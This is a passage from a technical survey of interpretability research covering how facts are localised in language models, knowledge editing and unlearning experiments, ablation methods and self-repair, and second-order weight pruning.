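This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem in LLaDA and Dream. Across layers, attribution had a rank correlation with causal tracing of 0.90 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. Park and Jo also set the MLP outputs to zero in groups of ten layers, and the resulting damage had rank correlations with tracing of 0.95 and 0.98, respectively. Different localisation methods can therefore agree well about where a model recalls facts, at least on average and at this resolution.

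### Where a model looks up a fact and where it reads it out

Circuit analysis treats the network as a graph of components and tries to find the connections that a task needs, and sometimes what each component does. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used it to separate two stages that occur when a model recalls a fact. In the fact-lookup stage, MLP layers add information about the subject to the residual stream, such as the sport an athlete plays. In the attribute-extraction stage, later attention heads and MLP layers take this information from the stream and turn it into an answer.

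To separate the stages, the researchers used path patching, which corrupts only what one component sends to another. They first looked for components that affect the answer without passing through other components, and assigned these to extraction. They then looked for the MLP layers with the largest effect on the answer through the extraction components, and assigned these to lookup.

For a dataset of 1,567 athletes in three sports, they used a simpler method. They trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict the athlete's sport from the activations, and they identified the lookup stage as the layers where its accuracy rose quickly. Accurate prediction doesn't prove that a model uses the information, as Saha and colleagues found, but the researchers then tested their choice of layers by editing them.

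Causal tracing and attribution patching score a component by its effect on the final output, so components from either stage can score highly. Guo and colleagues suspected that these methods favour extraction components, which are shared by many facts and have a large direct effect on the answer. Editing those components could change the answer to one kind of question but leave the fact in the residual stream, where another component could still read it.

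### Whether tracing finds the best layer to edit

Hase and colleagues tested whether the best place to edit a fact is the layer that stores it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, answered correctly. They gave each fact a false new answer using ROME, which changes a single matrix in one MLP layer, and repeated the edit at nine different layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. If the location of a fact matters, edits should work better at layers where that fact has a high tracing effect.

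Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

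One reason is that ROME worked at almost every layer. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. When an edit works at nearly any layer, success varies too little for the fact's location to predict much of it. But the result doesn't depend only on ROME's high success rate, since the researchers found much the same with other editing methods, reworded prompts, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL.

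They also changed the goal of the edit. Some versions erased the fact or strengthened it, and one trained the model to give the right answer even when the subject was noised, as in causal tracing. Adding the tracing effect as a predictor alongside the layer explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variance. The link was strongest in the version with noised subjects, which has little practical use.

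Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, changing one layer might override what other layers have added to the residual stream. They still think causal tracing shows where information about a fact appears during the computation, but they consider this a different question from where changing the weights would work best.

Results from masked diffusion models are more mixed. Park and Jo moved a four-layer editing window through each network and compared editing success at each position with the average tracing effect there. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, the tracing effect fell after the early-to-middle layers, but editing kept working over a much wider range of layers.

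The figure of 0.98 is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding. They tested whether the location of each fact predicts how well an edit to that fact works, while Park and Jo compared average patterns across layers. Tracing effects and editing success can both peak in the early-to-middle layers on average, even if a fact that traces to a late layer is just as easy to edit in an early one.

Tracing was a better guide to which token to use. In LLaDA and Dream, editing worked best at the last token of the subject, where tracing had also found the early site. In a smaller model, DiffuGPT-m, tracing peaked at the first token of the subject, but edits succeeded 91% of the time at the last token and 62% at the first. To choose the layers, Park and Jo tried every window on a separate set of facts and picked the best one, which was layers 1–4 in Llama 3 and 7–10 in Qwen2.5. This takes more computation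 than choosing layers from a tracing map, but has the advantage of measuring success directly.

### Unlearning with the right location already known

Inaccurate localisation could explain these results, in which case a more accurate method might still be useful. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, removed this uncertainty by deciding in advance where the model would store the knowledge.

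They used a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, with 10% as the forget set and the rest as the retain set. Their models were Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They treated an MLP layer's output as a sum

output = Σ_i m_i v_i,

where m_i is the activation of neuron i and v_i, the "value vector", is the row of weights through which that neuron writes to the residual stream. After training each model on the retain set, they chose 10% of all value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set. Whatever the model learned about the forget set must therefore come from changes to these vectors. Finally, they unlearned the forget set twice, once by changing only the vectors that stored it and once by changing only another random 10%.

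The table gives the area under the curve of forgetting against retention, where higher is better. WGA is a form of gradient ascent, which makes the unwanted answers less likely. NPO and DPO use those answers as negative examples, and RMU scrambles the model's internal representations of the unwanted material.

| Method | Llama, storing vectors | Llama, other vectors | OLMo, storing vectors | OLMo, other vectors |
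| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing the location made no clear difference. The effects were small, went in both directions, and were not statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). In a separate experiment without planted locations, random value vectors gave slightly better results than those chosen by three published localisation methods. Lee and colleagues conclude that there is no unique set of weights to change, and that a model can reach much the same result by adapting different ones.

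They also tried a more direct objective than training on the model's answers. They trained each MLP layer to reproduce the output of a model that had never seen the forget set. Changing the other vectors achieved this about as well as changing the ones that stored the knowledge.

The formula for the MLP layer suggests why. Suppose the storing vectors add a vector r to the residual stream whenever a certain author comes up. Training can reduce r to zero, or it can change other vectors in the same layer so that they add −r for this author. The later layers receive the same sum either way, so no test of the model's answers can distinguish the two cases. But in the second case the knowledge is still in the weights, and further training might bring it back by disturbing the vectors that cancel it. The main experiments of Lee and colleagues didn't include further training, so they don't show whether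 training had erased the knowledge or only cancelled it.

### Editing the lookup stage

Guo and colleagues tested for hidden knowledge, and their results favour localisation. They fine-tuned Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. In each version, they trained only the lookup components, components chosen by causal tracing, components chosen by attribution patching, or a random selection, keeping the number of weights the same. They also tried training the whole model.

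They then asked about the same athletes in a multiple-choice format that the edit had not used. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over to this format to any useful degree, and models with these edits gave the new sport over 40% more often than models edited using the other localisation methods. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

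Linear classifiers applied to the activations gave similar results. After edits guided by causal tracing, the classifiers could still identify the original sport from the early layers with nearly 100% accuracy. After edits to the lookup layers, they identified the original sport less often and the new sport at earlier layers. We would expect this if the lookup edits kept the old information out of the residual stream, while the edits guided by causal tracing changed how later components used it.

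The advantage did not appear in every task. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or American football player to golf, most choices of components worked about equally well. The retraining result also comes from one task. On the general facts in CounterFact, the dataset that Hase and colleagues used, retraining did not restore the original answers, whichever components the researchers had edited.

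Hase and colleagues and Guo and colleagues reach conclusions that conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Hase and colleagues measured whether the new answer appears when the prompt asks for the fact directly or in slightly different words, and editing any of many layers can achieve that. Guo and colleagues tested whether the old answer remains elsewhere in the model. The location of an edit may matter little for changing an answer but still matter for removing the information behind it.

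### Writing personal data into known weights

No one knows where a naturally trained model stores a fact, so it is hard to tell whether an unlearning method changes the right weights. Checking one localisation method against another is circular, because it only shows whether the two agree. According to *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), Ting-Yun Chang, Jesse Thomason and Robin Jia (2024) also found that attribution methods pick out largely the same neurons for different memorised texts, so these neurons don't show where any particular text is stored.

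Boglioni and colleagues got around this by writing synthetic personal data into weights they had chosen beforehand. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups. Each person had details such as an email address, a birth city, a phone number and a driver's licence number. Each group was assigned its own random 5% of the weights, scattered throughout the network except for a few parts such as the input embeddings and the last two layers. During training, text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights. They used a 1-billion-weight model from the OLMo 2 family and a 7-billion-weight model from OLMo 3. Data about three of the groups then served as the forget set, and data about the other three as the retain set.

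The test compares the weights before and after unlearning. Each weight gets a score for how much the unlearning method changed it, or how far the change reversed what the model had learned. Localisation precision is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups has a higher score than a random weight from elsewhere. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The researchers tried several scoring methods and reported the most favourable result for each unlearning method.

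The experiment compared three existing methods with OracleGrad, which is given the correct weights and can change only those. OracleGrad makes the forget set less likely while making the retain set more likely. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, can change any weight. AlphaEdit, originally a method for editing facts, changes MLP matrices in layers suggested by earlier causal-tracing work. MemFlex changes only the parts of the model where the forget and retain sets produce gradients in different directions. The results below are for email addresses in the smaller model. Recall is the share of tokens in the correct answer that the model still predicts.

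| Method | Recall of forget set | Recall of retain set | Localisation precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | 0.915 |

SimNPO removed most of the email addresses from the model's answers and preserved its performance on the retain set, but the changes were barely concentrated in the weights that stored the addresses. The precision scores were almost the same for the other kinds of data and for the larger model. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad never lowered them by more than 1.5. OracleGrad's high precision is expected, because the researchers gave it the location of the weights that stored the data.

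To test whether the data was gone, Boglioni and colleagues trained the unlearned models to answer questions about a separate group of people. They prompted each model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people had details leak at least once. Many email addresses leaked after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad. The researchers take this as evidence that precise changes erase data, while imprecise ones often only hide it.

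The numerical data fits this pattern less well. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, despite a precision close to chance. MemFlex, which also had a precision of about 0.5, leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. The larger model leaked less in general, but this could be because the attack is too weak for it. High precision therefore isn't necessary to pass this test.

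OracleGrad's advantage may also not come entirely from the location of the weights it changes. It uses a different training objective from the other methods, and that objective was not tested on a random set of weights. Lee and colleagues did compare the weights that store the information with random ones, but without further training. An experiment that combined OracleGrad's training with this comparison would show more directly whether changing the storing weights makes unlearning harder to reverse.

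The precision scores of AlphaEdit and MemFlex also need careful interpretation, because both methods choose whole matrices or modules, while the data is stored in individual weights scattered at random. Every large module contains about the same share of these weights, so even a method that chose the best modules would score close to chance unless it also changed the right weights more than the others inside each module. Boglioni and colleagues checked for this and found no improvement. In early tests, they also stored the data in whole attention heads and MLP neurons, and the models memorised it about as well. This setup would be a fairer test of methods that look for whole components.

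### How planted knowledge may differ

In ordinary training, every text can change every weight, so a fact may end up spread across the network, in directions shared with other facts. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memory in such models may not be very localised. A method given the exact location has an advantage in their test that it might not have in an ordinarily trained model, where there may be no small set of weights to find.

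Confining the data to a few weights also made it harder to learn. With 1% or 2% of the weights for each group, neither model memorised enough to be useful, and even with 5% they memorised less than in unrestricted training. The researchers compensated with repetition, using roughly 3.4 billion training tokens about the 1,200 people, or nearly 3 million per person. Few private individuals appear that often in natural training data, and a model may store information differently if it has seen it only a few times.

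The same problem affects the study by Lee and colleagues, who also confined the knowledge to chosen weights. They used 10% of the value vectors because the model then learned about as well as it did with unrestricted training, and they hoped this would make their findings more likely to apply to models in which all the weights were trained on the material. But they say it is unclear whether the findings do apply to such models.

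### Locations that move during training

Even an accurate map describes the model before the change, and the change can make the map out of date. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked the circuits for several tasks while fine-tuning Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each connection between two weight matrices, they measured how much interfering with it affected the output. Their "circuit distance" is the total change in these effects since the start of fine-tuning, after rescaling.

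Circuits moved on every task, including a gendered-pronoun test on which the model was already over 85% accurate. Connections involving attention moved much more than those involving MLP layers. The researchers associate attention with skills, such as continuing a repeated pattern, and MLP layers with factual knowledge. If they are right, a map of where a model carries out a skill becomes outdated faster than a map of where it stores a fact.

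They then tested whether a map made before fine-tuning helps. They located the 800 most important weight matrices for arithmetic and trained only those, while trying to preserve performance on general science questions. For comparison, they trained 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. Both versions did better than training the whole model, but the located matrices had no substantial advantage over the random ones. The benefit seems to come from training fewer weights rather than the right ones. This is easy to miss in a study that compares localised training only with full training.

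Unlearning factual knowledge was a partial exception. On WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biology, training the located matrices gave an error rate of 73.6% on the forget set, compared with 71.6% for random matrices. Accuracy on the science questions was also slightly higher, at 45.7% compared with 44.1%. When the target was the skill of continuing repeated patterns, the error rates were 95.5% for the located matrices and 95.2% for random ones. Chen and colleagues think localisation looks more useful than it is because researchers often test it on factual knowledge, where the important components move least.

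The researchers also fine-tuned the whole model first, located the important matrices, and then went back to the original model and trained only those. This worked better than using the original map, both for arithmetic and for the science questions. However, it requires fine-tuning the whole model to find out which weights to train. The researchers suggest that gradients might predict the later locations with less computation, since they indicate which weights training is about to change.

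## Testing a part by switching it off

Once researchers have found components that seem to perform a function, they usually switch them off and check what the model loses. To switch off a component, they replace its output with another value while the network processes a text, then let the later layers run as usual. The damage depends on the replacement value and on how the later layers respond to it.

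### Choosing the replacement value

| Ablation | What replaces the component's output |
| --- | --- |
| zero | zero |
| mean | its average over many inputs |
| resample | its output on another input, drawn at random |
| counterfactual | its output on a matched input without the relevant information, such as the same sentence with other names |
| optimal | the constant that does the least damage |

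Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing a component's value can harm the model. Deletion is the loss of the information the component provided about the particular input. Spoofing is the harm done by the new value itself, which may cause later layers to process the text as if it were a different text, or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion reflects how important the component is.

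Suppose a head adds 5 along some direction for every text. This constant carries no information, but the later layers have adjusted to it, so setting it to zero could cause large errors. Replacing it with its mean, which is also 5, changes nothing. But if a component outputs +1 for French text and −1 for English, its mean over a balanced set is 0, a value that the later layers never receive. Resampling avoids this, but half the time it supplies the value for the wrong language while the rest of the residual stream indicates the right one.

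Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different replacements on one scale. They take two matched prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let m be the midpoint of a component's two outputs, and Δ its output on the other prompt minus its output on this one. Replacing the output with v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

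A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is its value on the opposite prompt. If a neuron outputs 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, the midpoint m is 4, and Δ is −2 for the true statement. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement is a dose of −4. This lowers its output by 5, while switching to the false statement lowers it by only 2, so the ablation pushes the output two and a half times as far towards "false". For the false statement, Δ is 2 and the same ablation is a dose of +4, which exaggerates the neuron's normal signal instead of removing it. Setting the neuron to a mean of 4 is neutral for this pair, but for a pair with outputs of 6 and 5, it is a dose of −3 on the true statement.

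Optimal ablation replaces a part's output with the constant a* that keeps the model's output as close as possible to the original, averaged over many inputs. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent. Because a constant carries no information about the input, the replacement removes all the information the part provided about it. Any other replacement chosen independently of the input does at least as much damage on average, because its average damage is a weighted average of the damage done by fixed values, and no fixed value does less than a*. If such a replacement does more damage than a*, the excess must come from spoofing.

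The excess was large in GPT-2 small, where Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLP layers on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. The replacement therefore caused most of the damage that the three common methods measured. The methods also ranked components differently. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

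These figures come from one small model and one task, and researchers have to train the constant separately for every component and task. The best choice also depends on what an engineer plans to do with the component. Permanently deleting a head has the same effect as setting its output to zero, so the larger damage figure applies unless the engineer also adds the optimal constant to the network as a fixed bias.

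### Direct and total effects

At the end of a forward pass, the model turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Because the stream is a sum of component outputs, we can divide a logit into contributions from each component, as long as we hold the final rescaling of the stream fixed. A component's contribution is its direct effect on the logit. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when we ablate the component and let all later layers recompute their outputs.

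A component can also help the model indirectly, by supplying information that later components use. Ablating many heads in later layers does less damage than their direct effect suggests, even though ablation removes this indirect help too.

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct answer, and a researcher replaces its output with one that adds nothing. The direct effect changes by −2.0. If the logit falls by only 0.5, changes elsewhere in the network have restored the other 1.5. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as this difference:

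self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect = −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5.

If the logit had fallen by 3.0 instead, the result would be −1.0. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage, because later components work worse without the head.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first saw this kind of compensation in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit for this task in 2022. They ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over similar sentences with other names. Three "name mover" heads normally copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated these three, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the name. The researchers called these heads backup name movers. Some heads that normally suppress the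 right name also suppressed it less.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured the compensation again. The intact model gave the right name a logit 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Ablating all three name movers changed this margin by only 0.28, or 11%, because eight backup heads made up for the loss. This test alone would make the three heads look almost dispensable, even though they normally do most of the copying.

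McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-weight model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on 15 other prompts, and compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of attention layer 20 but hardly changed those of the other attention layers. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred answer, also lowered it less.

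In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was also quite regular. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating direct effect to later compensation explained 92% of the variance. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from training with dropout, but DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so it can't be a necessary cause.

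Both studies used narrow tasks, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on general text, in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families with up to 7 billion weights. For most models they used a million tokens, and for each head they averaged over the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. In all three families, many heads in later layers showed self-repair.

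The repair was incomplete on average, and it varied greatly from one token to the next. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted how much the logit would change when the head was switched off. On some tokens, the later components overcompensated, so the model did better without the head. Testing a component on a few dozen prompts could therefore make it look more or less important than it is.

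### Why later components compensate

Some self-repair needs no response from any other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating the head shortens the stream and reduces the factor to a smaller value, S′. Rushing and Nanda show that, if nothing else changes,

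change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the logit is 15, the direct effect is 2.0, and the rescaling factor S/S′ is 1.05. The logit changes by 0.75 − 2.10 = −1.35, so it falls by 0.65 less than the direct effect alone would imply. The rescaling also multiplies the logits of competing answers, so it helps the right answer only if its logit was already higher than theirs.

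Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, the factor fell on 91% with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across models and layers, rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because they had to limit each token's value to between 0% and 100%. They sometimes describe it as a share of the self-repair, but it is a share of the direct effect. In the example with a direct effect of 2.0, rescaling 30% of it would restore 0.6, which is 40% of the 1.5 restored in total.

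A second mechanism involves neurons that normally cancel part of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1.5. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.5 even though the neuron hasn't taken over the head's work. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often account for much of the repair. In over 40% of cases in the Llama model, a single one of the last MLP layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. In Pythia-160M, the neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt.

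Rushing and Nanda also suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal in the residual stream that the job is done. Ablating this head removes the signal, so a later head does the job. As evidence, they gave the backup heads in GPT-2 small the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, and the backup heads copied names. But they report informally that the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of heads that attend to the previous token or continue repeated patterns, so this explanation probably doesn't cover every kind of head.

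More recent studies have found that much of this compensation already happens before any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer partly reversed the one before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between their contributions. The researchers then varied how much of one layer's contribution reached the next. Doubling it strengthened the reversal. When they removed it, the next layer supported the missing contribution instead of reversing it, mostly in the earlier layers. Patrawala and colleagues caution that this support may have another cause. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there.

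Ahmad and colleagues tested whether compensating components switch on after a loss or respond gradually. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for slightly more than half of the logit margin between "true" and "false". They moved these core neurons in steps from their normal value (λ = 1) to their value on the opposite statement (λ = −1), and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the right answer. A component that switches on would show a jump at some point. Instead, 68 of the directions roughly followed a straight line,

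contribution = baseline + γλ.

Of these, 52 had a negative slope γ, so they helped more as the core signal weakened. The researchers call them counterweights. The other 16 had a positive slope and passed the core signal on. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the two intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, the intervention could reach ten heads of the indirect-object circuit, and seven of them followed the same law, all as counterweights.

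Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation only releases an existing coupling. Their evidence from the larger models comes from a single task with one-word answers. They also chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not be typical.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to rescaling, compared with the earlier figure of 30%. The importance of rescaling may depend largely on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda replaced the entire output of a head with its output on unrelated text, on the tokens where the head mattered most. Ahmad and colleagues gave one or two neurons the values they have on a nearly identical prompt, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream vector.

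### What a small effect can mean

If ablating a component does little damage, the component may be unimportant, or something else may be compensating for its loss. It may also be a backup that stays inactive until another component is removed. Suppose a network's output is a + b + c, where a = 1, b = ReLU(1 − 2a) and c is always zero. In the intact network, b and c are both zero, the output is equally sensitive to each, and ablating either one changes nothing. But if we set a to zero, b rises to 1 and keeps the output at 1, while c stays at zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves more generally that a component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect may not be enough to tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In such cases, only ablating components together can distinguish them.

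The result of a joint ablation also needs careful interpretation, because self-repair can have different causes. For the head with a direct effect of 2.0 and a total effect of 0.5, a later component could produce the 1.5 of self-repair by taking over the head's function (a backup) or by no longer cancelling its output (an eraser).

| | Backup | Eraser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later component's contribution with the head present | 0 | −1.5 |
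| Later component's contribution with the head ablated | 1.5 | 0 |
| Damage from ablating the head | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Damage from ablating the later component | 0 | −1.5 |
| Damage from ablating both | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Extra damage from the later component once the head is gone | 1.5 | 0 |

The interaction, which is the joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages, is the same in both cases, but the last row differs. Eliminating the function requires removing both components when there is a backup, whereas removing the head is enough when there is an eraser, and there is no further damage to find beyond what remains.

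Real components can fall between these two cases. A counterweight, as Ahmad and colleagues define it, needs only a negative slope. It may oppose the right answer in the intact model, or contribute almost nothing there and help once the signal is gone. The backup heads in GPT-2 small can't all be pure erasers. Ablating a pure eraser would have a smaller effect once the name movers are gone, but *Conditional Co-Ablation* identified most of the backup heads by looking for heads whose ablation then has a larger effect.

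### Choosing which components to ablate together

Ablating every pair of components takes many tests, because a network with n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, and each test has to run on many prompts. Its 36,864 MLP neurons make about 679 million pairs. Even testing every pair can miss a backup. If any one of three heads is enough for a task, ablating two of them does no damage. Finding the backup would require testing groups of three, and the 144 heads form 487,344 of those.

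When researchers know which components they want to remove, they can ablate them all first and then test each remaining component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* does this by measuring how much the effect of ablating a component grows once the known components are gone. With three name movers removed and 141 heads left to test, it needs two reference runs and two more for each head, or 284 runs over the set of prompts. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of components, n, rather than to n² as it would if every pair were tested.

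In this ranking, a known backup head scored higher than a head that isn't one with probability 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other groups of three heads at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage, the probability fell to about 0.40, slightly below chance. The method therefore doesn't simply pick out heads that matter more in any damaged network.

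Engineers can also use the weights to choose which pairs to test. For the 81 directions in the truth task, Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction a core neuron writes aligns with the direction the later component reads. This alignment had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the slope γ. It doesn't show the slope's sign, but an engineer could use it to shortlist pairs without running the model. A large gap between a head's direct and total effects is another reason to look for compensation. For pruning, where there may be billions of weights, engineers often estimate joint damage from second derivatives instead.

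Someone who has already decided what to prune can test the whole set at once. This measures the damage from removing that set, but it doesn't show that removing a smaller set would be safer. In GPT-2 small, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the margin for the right name by 3.68, while replacing only those of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit lowered it by about 4.7. Replacing more heads can do less damage because some heads lower the margin.

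Not every function seems to have a compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models used to represent whether something is alive, then searched the rest with the same method and found no substitute circuit that worked to any meaningful degree. The search ranked connections by their gradients, so it could have missed a backup spread over many weak connections.

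Backups can also appear or disappear as training continues. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied two heads that help Pythia-14M, a very small model, identify which meaning of an ambiguous word fits the context. At training step 2,000, ablating both heads did much more damage than ablating either one. By the end of training, ablating one of them did almost as much damage as ablating both. Self-repair may grow during fine-tuning. In preliminary tests on GPT-2 small, *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that the network compensated more for the loss of one name mover after further training on the indirect-object task. An engineer who fine-tunes a model after testing it would therefore have to repeat the joint ablations.

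## Pruning weights, heads and layers to shrink a model

A model with 7 billion weights has more than 10¹⁹ pairs of weights, too many to ablate one by one. Engineers who prune a model to save memory or computation therefore use derivatives to estimate the damage. Many current methods build on two papers from the early 1990s, which differ mainly in whether they account for coupling between weights.

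### Predicting damage from second derivatives

Training ends near a minimum of the loss, where the first derivatives g are close to zero. In the second-order estimate of damage, gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ, this leaves only the term with H, the matrix of second derivatives, also called the Hessian. Deleting weight q means δ_q = −w_q, and deleting a whole set of weights costs

½ Σ_q h_qq w_q² + Σ_{p<q} h_pq w_p w_q.

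The first sum adds up the effects of each removal on its own, and the second adds up the interactions between pairs of removals. To second order, two removals are therefore independent when h_pq is zero.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, dropped the second sum. Their network for reading handwritten digits had only about 2,600 adjustable weights, but its Hessian had 6.5 million entries. Computing just the diagonal entries takes about as much work as computing the gradient. Their method ranks the weights by ½h_qq w_q², deletes those with the lowest scores, retrains the network and repeats. Magnitude pruning, which is simpler still, deletes the weights closest to zero. This amounts to assuming that h_qq is the same for every weight.

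The predicted damage agreed well with the actual damage for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the weights. After that, the actual damage was larger than predicted. Le Cun and colleagues attributed this to the neglected interactions, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and to the second-order formula, which is less accurate for the larger weights deleted last. The first 800 deletions already involve about 320,000 interactions.

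In Optimal Brain Surgeon, Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the whole Hessian. They found strong off-diagonal terms in every network they examined. Their method deletes weight q and lets all the other weights move to wherever they best make up for the loss. Minimising ½δᵀHδ under the condition δ_q = −w_q gives

δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · H⁻¹e_q, at a cost of w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq),

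where e_q is the vector with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. If H is diagonal, [H⁻¹]_qq is 1/h_qq, the other weights stay where they are, and the cost is the same as in Optimal Brain Damage.

### A two-weight example

Take two weights, w = (1, 1), and a Hessian with 1 on the diagonal and r off it. These could be the weights of a neuron that computes x₁ + x₂, where r is the correlation between its two inputs.

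| | r = 0 | r = 0.9 | r = −0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of removing one weight, other fixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of removing both | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Cost of removing one and adjusting the other | 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| New value of the survivor | 1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Further cost of removing the survivor | 0.5 | 1.805 | 0.005 |

Optimal Brain Damage predicts that removing both weights will raise the error by 1.0 in all three cases. When r is 0.9, the two inputs are nearly the same, so one of them multiplied by 1.9 can replace both. Removing one weight and adjusting the other in this way raises the error by only 0.095, but the network then needs the remaining weight. An engineer who scored each weight at the start and deleted both based on those scores would expect the error to rise by 0.19, but it would rise by 1.9. Optimal Brain Surgeon avoids this mistake by updating the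 weights and recalculating the scores after every deletion.

When r is −0.9, the inputs nearly cancel and the neuron's output is small, so deleting both weights increases the loss less than deleting one and leaving the other unchanged. A method that scores weights separately would miss this. *The Optimal BERT Surgeon* (2022) scores groups of weights together. For a group Q, the increase in loss is ½w_Qᵀ([H⁻¹]_QQ)⁻¹w_Q, which gives 1 + r for this pair.

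### SparseGPT and Wanda

A single matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights, and its full Hessian would have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. Methods for large models therefore set themselves an easier goal. They prune each matrix so that its own output changes as little as possible on a few sample texts, known as calibration data. If X holds the inputs that the matrix W receives on those texts, they look for a pruned matrix Ŵ that minimises

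‖WX − ŴX‖².

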